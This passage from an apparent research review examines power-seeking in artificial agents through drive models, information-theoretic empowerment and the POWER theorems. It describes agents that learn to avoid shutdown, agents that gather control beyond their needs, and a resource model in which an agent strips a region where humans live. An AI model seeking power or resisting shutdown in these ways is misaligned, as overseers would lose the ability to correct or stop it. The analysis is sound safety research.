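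Across all the travel times and interruption rates tested, the best settings had cross-inhibition stronger than decay. One motivation then stays high and the other low, so the animal finishes more of one activity before spending time travelling to the other. When decay is stronger, both motivations settle at similar levels and the animal switches more often. The best and worst settings differed by a little over 12% on average, a moderate gain.

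Monitoring a drive depends on where the inhibition acts. In Revelle's model the actions inhibit each other, and a suppressed tendency visibly grows. In the model of Marshall and colleagues the motivations inhibit each other, so a motivation can be low while the deficit behind it remains large, and a low reading would be poor evidence that the drive had gone away. Behaviour may not reveal which mechanism is at work. Marshall and colleagues recall that two older models, one with cross-inhibition and one with positive feedback, produced patterns too similar to tell apart.

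Real animals behave less regularly than these equations predict. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, let 15 hungry and thirsty mice choose repeatedly between food and water. The mice stayed with one reward for a run of choices and then switched suddenly, rather than satisfying one need completely before turning to the other or alternating regularly once the needs were equal. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time. Stimulating neurons with light to produce artificial thirst made a switch to water more likely but did not guarantee one.

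*A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* (Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues, 2020) models such switching as a particle moving randomly in a landscape with two valleys, one per motivation. A stronger drive deepens its valley, so the particle stays there longer. The particle can jump out by chance, or a growing rival drive can erase the valley it is in. If both drives are strong and equal, the valleys can merge and the agent dithers. The paper's simulated robot, which had to leave a warm area to find food, set out and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to complete the trip.

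Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, gave a simulated agent competing drives for security and arousal, represented by neural populations that inhibit each other. The agent kept mostly to its home corner and the walls, with occasional trips across the open centre, much as a rodent does. They also tested briefly inhibiting all drives after the agent satisfied one, so that the satisfied drive would not continue to control the agent's behaviour.

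Social needs are the closest equivalent to an affiliation drive. The agents in *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) become hungry or lonely and perform whichever behaviour has the highest intensity. In *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots*, a robot's need for interaction rises by one point every five seconds, up to 90, and playing a game with a person satisfies it. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that mice turned from companions to food as their hunger rose. An affiliation drive meant to restrain a power drive could similarly fail when the power drive was strongest. No experiment here tests that case, because none of these agents has a power drive.

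### Four forms of restraint

Subtraction, division, mutual inhibition and a threshold all lower the tendency to seek power, but they lead to different behaviour. The table compares them for three levels of pressure towards power, with a restraint of strength 2. Subtraction takes 2 from the pressure but never goes below zero. Division divides the pressure by $1+2$. The threshold blocks any pressure below 2 and leaves pressures of 2 or more unchanged. For mutual inhibition, the restraint is a rival drive with a pressure of 2, and each active drive subtracts twice its own strength from the other.

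| Pressure towards power | Subtraction | Division | Mutual inhibition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |

Subtraction removes weak pressure completely but barely affects strong pressure. Negaction works this way, as does the competition between responses in *A multilayer drift‐diffusion broadcast model*, a model of how animals time their choices. If the pressure can build up without limit, a fixed subtraction only delays its effect.

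Division reduces every pressure by the same proportion. Of the forms in the table, it holds back strong pressure best, but it never reduces pressure to zero, so an agent with nothing else to do would still seek some power. It also doesn't change how different routes to power rank. Multiplying by a fraction has the same effect, and the six-legged robot in *A hexapod walker using a heterarchical architecture for action selection* scales its behaviours this way. The robot's motivation units also inhibit each other, so it combines two forms of inhibition.

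When two drives inhibit each other, the result can depend on which was active first. At a pressure of 3, the power drive stays at zero if the rival drive was active first, but runs at full strength if the power drive was active first. An agent can therefore behave well in a test that starts with the rival drive active and badly in the same test when it starts with the power drive active. At a pressure of 10, the power drive dominates from either start, and the rival no longer restrains it.

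With a threshold, power-seeking appears without warning, so the agent shows none at a pressure of 1.9 and the full amount at 2.1. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz pictured motivation as a reservoir that fills until a valve opens, which combines a threshold with build-up. MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture reviewed in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), uses a movable threshold to decide whether a new urge may interrupt the current activity. This protects a task from distraction, but it would equally protect power-seeking that had already started.

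### The inhibited power motive

Psychologists have a separate idea of restraint specific to people with a strong power motive, which McClelland and his colleagues called activity inhibition. Researchers measure it by counting negations in stories that people write about pictures. Rösch, Stanton and Schultheiss (2013), in *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions*, used software to count the word "not" and its contractions. Participants averaged about eight in 919 words. A person who scores high on both power motivation and activity inhibition has an "inhibited power motive".

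Early researchers took the count as a sign that a person could hold back impulses. More recent work treats it as a sign of a tendency to engage emotional processing in the right hemisphere of the brain, which helps people adjust to difficult social situations. The early interpretation suggests giving an agent a mechanism that restrains its power drive, while the recent one suggests improving the agent's perception of other people.

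Rösch and colleagues showed faces to 84 students and asked how aroused each picture made them feel. A stronger power motive went with more arousal at neutral faces among students low in activity inhibition, but not among those high in it. Students with an inhibited power motive felt more aroused by every emotional expression except happiness, which made them feel less aroused. Their responses depended more on what a face conveyed, which fits the recent reading slightly better. The result for neutral faces was statistically weak, with a $p$-value of 0.041 that rose to 0.09 when the researchers split participants into high and low scorers.

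Rösch and colleagues cite work linking an inhibited power motive to more persuasive communication and greater social and economic success. An artificial agent with this profile might therefore gain more influence while causing fewer crude conflicts.

No published artificial agent appears to implement activity inhibition. Merrick and Shafi's power curve comes nearest, but its avoidance term depends only on the size of an incentive and ignores other people's reactions. Copying the measurement by training a language model to write "not" more often would be pointless, because it would change the model's prose and we would learn little about its motives. An implementation would need a variable that makes the expression of a power drive depend on its likely effect on others. It would also need a test of whether the agent then gains less power or just gains it more smoothly.

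### Evidence from people and the gap for trained AI

The best evidence that a tendency's strength depends on its history comes from studies of human achievement. If success satisfies a tendency and failure does not, people should try harder after failing and ease off after succeeding. Revelle and Edward Michaels used this idea in 1976 to reconcile two theories that disagreed about whether people work hardest on moderately difficult or very difficult tasks. Repeated failure on a hard task builds motivation, so people can eventually work harder on it than on a moderately difficult one. The idea that inhibition only delays action also led to the prediction that anxiety harms performance mainly at the start of a task.

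Revelle and Condon write that few researchers compared the simulations with human behaviour, and they name a 1987 achievement study by Virginia Blankenship as an important exception. Revelle also reports that simple versions of the model do not reproduce how talking time is divided in larger discussion groups, where extraverts take a larger share and introverts a smaller one. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested whether a thwarted power motive accumulates like a thwarted achievement motive.

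No one writes down the basic variables, such as a power tendency or an inhibition matrix, for AI systems trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical weights in small steps to improve a score. Revelle compares his tendencies to the hidden units of a neural network, so a network could in principle learn something similar. But the comparison shows only that the equations fit inside a network, not whether training produces them.

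In Revelle's model, a success immediately lowers the tendency behind it, while learning would strengthen the connections that produce that tendency over a longer period. Training that reinforces rewarded actions also has the strengthening effect, but it has no built-in equivalent of the immediate drop. An agent rewarded for gaining influence would therefore become more inclined to seek it, and might not pause after gaining some. The learning part of Revelle's software is still under development, according to the R Documentation page for the simulation.

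Two recent proposals would deliberately add drives to AI agents. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) computes an urge from the gap between a need and its target, and the urge can rise sharply when the gap is large. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes an internal drive, trained across many environments, that can maintain, weaken or stop whatever an agent is pursuing. A designer could inspect an explicit urge variable more easily than a learned one, but a persistent drive could keep an agent pursuing something its operators wanted it to drop.

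To show that drives compete inside an existing system, researchers would have to find an internal quantity that grows while the system cannot act on it and falls once it does, then change that quantity directly and see whether power-seeking changes as the model predicts. A simpler behavioural test would be to block an agent's access to some form of influence for different lengths of time and measure how hard it pursues that influence afterwards. If the length of the wait made no difference, the model's central assumption would be false for that agent.

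## Empowerment as a measure of an agent's control

The models of a power motive used payoff or difficulty as a stand-in for how much control a goal would give an agent. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a more direct measure, which they called empowerment and defined as the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes. They wanted a single quantity that would cover the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and the money in a person's bank account, since each gives the organism more options.

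### Actions as a message

Information theory describes communication as a signal passing from a sender through a channel to a receiver. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the signal, the world as the channel and the agent's own sensors as the receiver. If someone could infer the agent's actions from the later sensor reading alone, those actions made a difference the agent can perceive.

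Mutual information measures how much of the signal gets through. Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S$ the sensor reading after the last of them. Then

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the reading before the actions are known, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a choice among $N$ equally likely outcomes has $\log_2 N$ bits.

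Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always does the same thing sends no information, however much it could do. Channel capacity avoids this by using whichever mix of actions $p(a)$ sends the most, and the empowerment of a state $s$ is this capacity:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S \mid s).$$

The best mix of actions only scores the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that this mix does not predict what the agent will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of the agent's body and surroundings, and a poor controller may fail to use that empowerment.

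### Five actions on a grid

Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one cell in one of four directions. If it moves into a wall, it stays in place. The agent can always see its own position. Each action has only one possible result from a given position, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, show that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

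| Position | Cells the agent can be in after one step | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 |
| Shutdown, with no way out | 1 | 0 |

The agent has five actions in every row, including the last, where none of them has any effect. If the agent chose its five actions equally often in the corner, it would stay put 60% of the time and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. The definition needs a maximum because other choices can give a higher value, and here making the three cells equally likely raises it to 1.58 bits.

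When outcomes are random, an agent can have many possible futures but little control over which one occurs. An agent in a room with two buttons and two exits has one bit of empowerment if each button reliably opens its own exit. If each button opens its own exit 90% of the time and the other exit otherwise, the agent has 0.53 bits. If both buttons open an exit at random, the agent can still end up in either of two places, but its choice makes no difference. $H(S)$ and $H(S \mid A)$ are then both one bit, so empowerment is zero.

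Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed a box on an open grid and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps. When the agent could both see and push the box, its empowerment was 5.93 bits far from the box and rose to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because there the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

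Empowerment is an incomplete measure of power because it counts only effects that the agent can sense. It leaves out, for example, changes to people's lives that the agent never observes. It also doesn't measure how much an outcome matters, so a reliable choice between two desk lamps and one between war and peace both count as one bit.

### Seeking empowered states

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a better state or by changing its sensors and actuators. In the first case, the designer uses the empowerment of each state as the reward, and the agent maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t \mathcal{E}(s_t)$ with discount rate $\gamma$.

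The earlier example with a hub and a shutdown state shows how such an agent behaves. Over one step, the start state has 1 bit of empowerment, the hub has 1.58, and shutdown and the three end states, A, B and C, have 0. The agent goes to the hub even though it has no use for A, B or C, and then has to move on. If it could also stay at the hub, the hub would have four possible next states and 2 bits of empowerment, and the agent would remain there forever. An agent with its reward at A would go straight through the hub to A.

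*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment, the quantity defined above, is the control an agent could exert from a state. Effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of behaviours does exert. A hiker maximises potential empowerment by climbing to a peak with many trails and staying there, and effective empowerment by heading down different trails on different days. In one of the paper's grids, where a key opened areas that were otherwise closed, the agent maximising potential empowerment fetched the key and carried it to the middle of the room.

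Such an agent also avoids being shut down, because a state in which no action has any effect has zero bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe this as a natural drive to avoid death. The designer does not need to mention death, as long as the agent's world model includes the fact that its actions stop working afterwards.

### The horizon and the cost of computing it

The horizon, the number of steps $n$, can change which states have the highest empowerment. On a grid without walls, the agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, which is 5 cells in one step and 61 in five. With a one-step horizon, the middle of a room with walls one step away has the same empowerment as an open field. In the 10 by 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41 bits.

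A very long horizon is no better. If the agent can reach all 100 cells of the maze from anywhere, every cell has an empowerment of 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent sees no differences worth acting on. This is the only limit on power-seeking built into the measure, and it takes effect only once the agent can already reach everything.

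A discount rate $\gamma$ can replace the fixed horizon. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues use a random horizon that tends to be longer when $\gamma$ is closer to 1. In a grid with two halves joined by a door, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 gave high empowerment both at the door and in the middle of each half. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.95 moved the high values to the door, from which the agent can quickly reach either half.

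The computation needed to calculate empowerment grows quickly with the number of steps. With five actions, there are about 9.8 million possible sequences over ten steps. In a world with randomness, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with some probability on every sequence and repeatedly shifts probability towards the sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average. An agent needs an empowerment value for every state it might visit, and a model of what each sequence does there. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) described the algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while operating, and *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) still called channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute".

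Another problem is that empowerment can be infinite in continuous worlds. Without noise, an agent could in principle make any number of tiny, distinguishable changes to its position, and each would count as a separate outcome.

### Skills as an estimate of empowerment

For two decades, these costs confined most experiments to small grids and simple control problems. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, replaced action sequences with learned skills. A skill is a policy with an extra input, a vector $z$, and different values of $z$ produce different behaviour. Their method, called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment", trains three neural networks together:

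- A classifier looks at where a skill started and where the agent was some time later, and guesses which skill it was.
- A skill policy earns reward when the classifier guesses correctly, so it learns skills that lead to recognisably different places.
- A second policy earns reward for reaching states from which the skills score well on average.

The classifier's success gives a lower bound on mutual information. An outcome that makes the true skill twice as likely as chance contributes one bit. The second policy therefore moves toward states from which the agent has already learned to do many different things. Each training episode runs this policy for 100 steps, then runs a randomly drawn skill for the remaining steps.

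Ji and colleagues tried SEE in three simulated environments, one of them in two versions. One environment has an ant, a walking robot, in a closed arena with a ball. BuilderBench has a robot gripper and three cubes. Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. For each environment, the researchers chose which variables counted towards empowerment.

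| Environment | What counts | Result of the first 100 steps | What the skills then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | The full state, 42 numbers | The ant stands near the centre | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | The ant stands near the ball | Kick the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The cubes' positions | The gripper waits by the cubes | Knock the cubes in different directions |
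| Craftax-Classic | The player's inventory | The player has materials and tools | Build, mine and make more tools |

With two older methods for maximising empowerment, the ant barely moved in the first environment and did not reliably reach the ball in the second. In Craftax-Classic, SEE completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode without any reward from the game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent exploring without such a reward. The comparison is somewhat loose because the amount of training is unclear. The main text gives 1 billion training steps, while the list of settings gives 2 billion, excluding the 0.9 extra simulated steps per step used to train the classifier.

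Achievements are also an imperfect sign of empowerment. One variant of SEE scored above 9, but its estimates were no longer a lower bound on empowerment. Another variant, with a more flexible classifier, gave a higher empowerment estimate for the ant than SEE did, although the ant explored less. A classifier can learn to recognise skills from tiny movements, which raises the number of bits without giving the agent useful control. Ji and colleagues added noise to the classifier's inputs in the continuous environments to discourage this.

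### Accruing power, spending it and staying alive

Ji and colleagues describe their agents as accruing empowerment and then spending it. In one Craftax-Classic episode, the player collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword before switching from the first phase to the second. From that point, different skills led it to build a pickaxe, collect stone, make a furnace, plant a tree, sleep or defeat an enemy. In the episodes they show, estimated empowerment rose during the first phase.

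The researchers fixed the switch at step 100, so the agent doesn't decide when to stop gaining control. Without that fixed switch, the first policy would have no incentive to hand over to the second, like the agent that stays at the hub. The drives in Revelle's simulations weaken as the agent acts on them, but nothing in this objective weakens as the agent gains control. The experiment therefore shows what a power-seeking policy collects and what a second policy can do with it, but not whether a power-seeking agent would ever choose to use what it has collected.

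More surprisingly, the Craftax-Classic agents learned to survive without being rewarded for it. They learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, and early in training they built shelters from plants and crafting tables. The researchers had even left health out of the measure because they worried that including it would produce skills for lowering health. Staying alive was still useful because the measure included control over the inventory, which a dead player cannot change.

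Survival is therefore an instrumental goal even here, where power is the final goal. A designer who narrows the kind of power an agent wants cannot assume that its behaviour will be equally narrow. The evidence consists of selected episodes, with one training run per survival example, rather than a measured survival rate, so it makes the behaviour believable but does not establish how reliable it is.

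### Agents with other goals

All of these agents sought power because their training rewarded it. The study would support a broader claim about power-seeking if agents with ordinary tasks had also gathered resources they did not immediately need. It includes only one such comparison, an agent rewarded for each step it stayed alive. That agent learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. A shelter and a sword might have helped it, but it apparently managed without a large stock of tools. Because this result comes from one simple goal in one game, it is only weak evidence against the idea that any goal will produce the full set of behaviours.

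Maximising empowerment can easily conflict with pursuing a particular goal. Salge and colleagues note that an empowerment maximiser will not seek a desired state that has low empowerment. An agent whose goal is to be in a dead end, however, should go there and give up its options.

The connection is stronger for an agent that does not yet know its goal. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and that the agent then picks the skill that best suits those rewards. They prove that its average reward is at least about half the mutual information between its skills and later states, so high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt. The bound uses natural units of information (0.69 per bit) and rewards scaled to the number of states.

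The more empowered of two states is not always the better one. Suppose one state gives reliable access to two outcomes, for 1 bit of empowerment. Another gives access to three, but the agent hits its target only 80% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two, for 0.66 bits. If each outcome's reward comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an agent that then aims for the best outcome averages a reward of 0.56 from the first state and slightly more, 0.59, from the second, even though the second is less empowered.

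The guarantee disappears when rewards depend mainly on things the agent can't control, or in continuous worlds where rewards vary smoothly. In a continuous world, an agent might have a huge number of distinguishable skills that all end within a millimetre of each other, and the choice among them would matter for hardly any goal. Using empowerment to predict what goal-directed agents will do therefore requires an assumption about which goals they are likely to have.

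### Empowerment and POWER

Empowerment is defined without a reward function, whereas POWER takes the value an optimal agent could obtain and averages it over many reward functions. Turner and colleagues consider POWER the better measure for MDPs. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between odd and even horizons, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. Newer definitions meet some of these objections. *The Geometry of Empowerment* uses the discount rate to set the timescale, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* counts information in the agent's whole path, not only its endpoint. But empowerment still counts every distinguishable future,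 even when no plausible goal would favour one over another. POWER counts a future only through the reward it might bring, which makes it better suited to claims about agents with goals, but it requires choosing which reward functions to include in the average.

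## Theorems on why most goals make power useful

In the shutdown-and-hub example, the agent went to the hub under three of the four simplest goals. A theorem about "most goals" must also cover more complicated goals and other maps. It needs a rule for counting goals, since there are infinitely many ways to assign rewards to states. An early formal model of instrumental convergence avoided the counting problem by working with one goal at a time.

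### A model of resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. The agent acts in every region. Some actions consume or produce resources, which the agent can use in any region. Its utility is the sum of its utilities for each region's final state, and it always picks a strategy that maximizes this sum. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where humans live. If it can extract resources there without using up more than it gains, and they let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

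In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent wants ones, burning a bit yields a unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. If each region has ten bits and at least ten bits elsewhere are zero, the agent burns at least nine of the ten bits in a region it doesn't care about. If it does care about the region, it sets bits to one or burns them, and leaves at most one zero. Either way, it overrides the arrangement the inhabitants preferred. The theorem covers every utility function that meets its conditions, but doesn't show how many do. It also assumes that the agent knows all the consequences of its actions and isn't part of the universe it acts on.

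### The definition of POWER

POWER builds on the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, which is the largest total discounted reward an agent can earn from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Turner and colleagues average this value over many reward functions and rescale it:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which the theorist has to choose. Dividing by $\gamma$ cancels the discount on the next step, the first one the agent can influence. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns a total into an average per step.

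Assume each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in shutdown stays there whatever its goal, so if shutdown has reward $r$, its optimal value is $r/(1-\gamma)$, as for any permanent state with that reward. Subtracting $r$ leaves $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, and the factor in front reduces this to $r$, so POWER at shutdown is the average of $r$, which is 1/2. At the hub, the same steps leave the largest of the rewards at A, B and C. The largest of $n$ such rewards averages $n/(n+1)$, so POWER at the hub is 3/4.

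| State | What the formula leaves for one reward function | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The reward of shutdown | 1/2 |
| A, B or C | The reward of that state | 1/2 |
| Hub | The largest reward among A, B and C | 3/4 |
| Start, as $\gamma$ approaches 1 | The largest reward among shutdown, A, B and C | 4/5 |

The POWER of 1/2 at shutdown is the average reward of an agent with no choices, so a state's POWER should be measured by how far it exceeds 1/2. Empowerment, in contrast, is zero at shutdown.

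Moving from the start state to the hub lowers the agent's POWER slightly, from 0.8 to 0.75, because shutdown is no longer available. Turner and colleagues still count this move as power-seeking because their definition compares actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average, and the alternative here would have lowered POWER to 0.5.

POWER values also depend on the distribution over goals. If its only goal gives a reward of 1 in shutdown and 0 everywhere else, then shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0. A general claim that the hub offers more power has to hold across many distributions.

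### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Suppose the agent judges a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited future. States it only passes through don't affect this average, so it heads for whichever permanent state has the largest reward. If rewards are independent and uniform, each of the four permanent states is equally likely to have the largest reward, so shutdown is the best choice for a quarter of reward functions.

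This figure still depends on a particular distribution. We can avoid this by assigning four different numbers, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, to the four permanent states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the largest number in 6 of the 24 orders, and the agent should go to the hub in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split, so we don't have to assume how likely each set of numbers is.

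The orbit of a reward function is the set of all such rearrangements. Turner and colleagues also shuffle the rewards of the start and the hub, which gives 720 permutations if all six rewards differ. Shutdown is best in 180 of them, still a quarter.

In these theorems, "most reward functions favour X over Y" means that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour X as strictly favour Y. Ties don't count for either side. If every state has the same reward, the orbit's only member is a tie, so the condition holds with zero on each side. The theorems also cover orbits of probability distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is the special case of a distribution that puts all its weight on that function.

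"Most" therefore doesn't mean most of the goals people would give a machine. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, and that some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises philosophical objections to these results and to the resource model, which the next section covers.

### Keeping options open

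The first main theorem compares two actions available in the same state, a narrow action and a wide one. It requires that exchanging certain pairs of states turns every course open to the agent after the narrow action into a course open to it after the wide one, with the two matching at every time step. The agent must also be able to reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions now.

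Under those conditions, the wide action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the narrow action is, in every orbit and at every discount rate. If the agent also can't return to the fork after the narrow action, the wide action leads to at least as much POWER as the narrow action does, for most distributions with bounded rewards.

The original example narrowly misses these conditions because shutdown is one step from the start, while A, B and C are two steps away. Adding a corridor between the start and shutdown makes the timing match. Swapping the corridor with the hub, and shutdown with A, then turns the course through the corridor to shutdown into the course through the hub to A.

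The proof uses the same exchange. It starts with any reward function for which the corridor is strictly better than the hub, then swaps the rewards of the corridor and the hub, and those of shutdown and A. The agent can now earn exactly what it used to earn through the corridor by going through the hub to A. The corridor now yields what the hub and A used to yield, which was less, so the hub is now better.

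Doing the same swap twice restores the original rewards, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Every reward function that favours the corridor therefore has its own partner that favours the hub, and the first kind can't outnumber the second. This argument doesn't use B and C, but they supply extra reward functions that favour the hub, which put it strictly ahead in some orbits.

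### Where average-reward agents end up

The second main theorem applies only to agents that maximise average reward, which removes the requirement about timing. For these agents, a policy's value depends only on its long-run pattern, meaning how often the agent visits each state over an unlimited future. In the example, the possible patterns are staying in shutdown, in A, in B or in C.

Suppose that swapping some states turns every pattern in one set into a pattern in a second set, and that neither set shares a state with any remaining pattern that could be the unique best for some goal. Then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make it optimal to end up in the second set as in the first. This covers the original example without the corridor, because swapping shutdown with A is enough.

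It follows that for any state where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, as long as the agent can reach at least one other such state. The agent may still pass through a state it can leave, as a robot might repeatedly cross a spot in the middle of a room where it could idle. But it can't leave shutdown, so when ending up elsewhere is optimal, it has to avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where a ghost can end the game at once while other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns open. Most reward functions over the game's states favour survival, even though few of them resemble its normal score.

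One swap guarantees only a ratio of one to one. The example allows three swaps, because the reward of shutdown can trade places with the reward of A, B or C. If shutdown had the strictly largest reward, each swap moves that reward to a different state, so the three resulting reward functions are all different. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to three that favour the hub, which explains the split of 18 to 6. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved the general version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If the larger set contains $n$ suitable copies of the smaller one, at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

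### Where the symmetry fails

A one-step delay can reverse the result. This happens in the map without the corridor when $\gamma$ is 0.9, the start and the hub have a reward of 0, and the four permanent states have rewards of 1, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 in any order. Going through the hub postpones the permanent reward by one step, so even a reward of 1 is worth only as much as a reward of 0.9 at shutdown. The reward at shutdown is always at least 0.93, so the agent should shut down in all 24 permutations.

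The first theorem still fails even when the hub's reward is shuffled too. There are 360 ways to assign rewards of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to the six states. At $\gamma=0.1$, shutdown is best in 192 of them.

A particular reward distribution can favour the hub even where no theorem guarantees this for every orbit. If rewards are independent and uniform on all states, shutdown is best with probability $1/2 - \gamma/4$, which is 0.275 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and below one half for every $\gamma > 0$.

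Randomness can break the symmetry even for average reward. Suppose the hub had only one exit, which sent the agent to A or B on a coin flip. Its expected average reward would be halfway between the rewards of A and B, and no exchange of states turns a sure outcome into a coin flip. If one of the three permanent states has reward 1 and the others 0, two of the three arrangements favour the hub, but if two have reward 1 and the third has 0, two of the three favour shutdown. Neither choice is therefore better for most arrangements in every orbit. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to satisfy. Their theorems also cover only finite environments that the agent can observe completely.

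Even without these problems, the state with more POWER isn't always on the best route. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with three end states available, while another leads to a state with only two of those three. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ approaching 1, POWER is 3/4 after the first action and 2/3 after the second, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with 1/3. For most goals, the more powerful state is a detour on the way to one of the two shared end states, and an agent that already knows its goal gains nothing from keeping the third available. This conflict doesn't arise, at least for average reward, when the two actions lead to separate sets of end states and one set contains a copy of the other.

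POWER also assumes perfect knowledge. On this definition, a person choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy the agent knows. Their example has two rooms with an enormous number of levers. In the first, half the levers lead to one ending and half to another. In the second, one lever leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent with perfect knowledge has more power in the second room, but an agent that learns by trial and error has more power in the first, because it will probably never find the two special levers in the second.

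### Retargetability in place of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. Their theorem is about decision rules that take a parameter, such as a reward function, and return a probability for each outcome. It compares a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, with a larger set, such as A, B and C.

A parameter setting favours a set if it makes the rule more likely to choose from that set than from the other. The rule is retargetable $n$ times from the small set to the large one if each orbit has $n$ permutations, each of which turns every setting in the orbit that favours the small set into one that favours the large set. The new settings must belong to the collection under study, and different permutations must never produce the same setting. Every orbit then has at least $n$ times as many settings that favour the large set as settings that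 favour the small one.

One rule of this kind is Boltzmann choice, under which better outcomes are more likely but not certain. If outcome $i$ has reward $r_i$, the agent chooses it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}.$$

When the temperature $T$ is low, the agent chooses the best outcome almost every time, and when it is very high, the agent chooses almost at random. Suppose an agent chooses among the four permanent states this way, and their rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order.

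| Reward of shutdown | Permutations | Chance of shutdown, $T=1$ | Chance of shutdown, $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.644 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.237 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.087 | 0.221 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.032 | 0.181 |

At $T=1$, this agent isn't optimal, since it goes to the hub 36% of the time even when shutdown has the largest reward. But shutdown is more likely than the hub in 6 permutations and less likely in 18, the same split as for an optimal agent. At $T=5$, the hub is more likely in all 24, because the agent chooses more evenly among the four endings, three of which lie beyond the hub.

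Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for several other rules, including one that picks at random among outcomes above a threshold and one that picks the worst outcome. This breadth makes the theorem less useful for predicting purposeful behaviour, because it also covers an agent that ignores its reward function and picks one of the four endings at random. That agent usually passes through the hub too, but not because power is useful.

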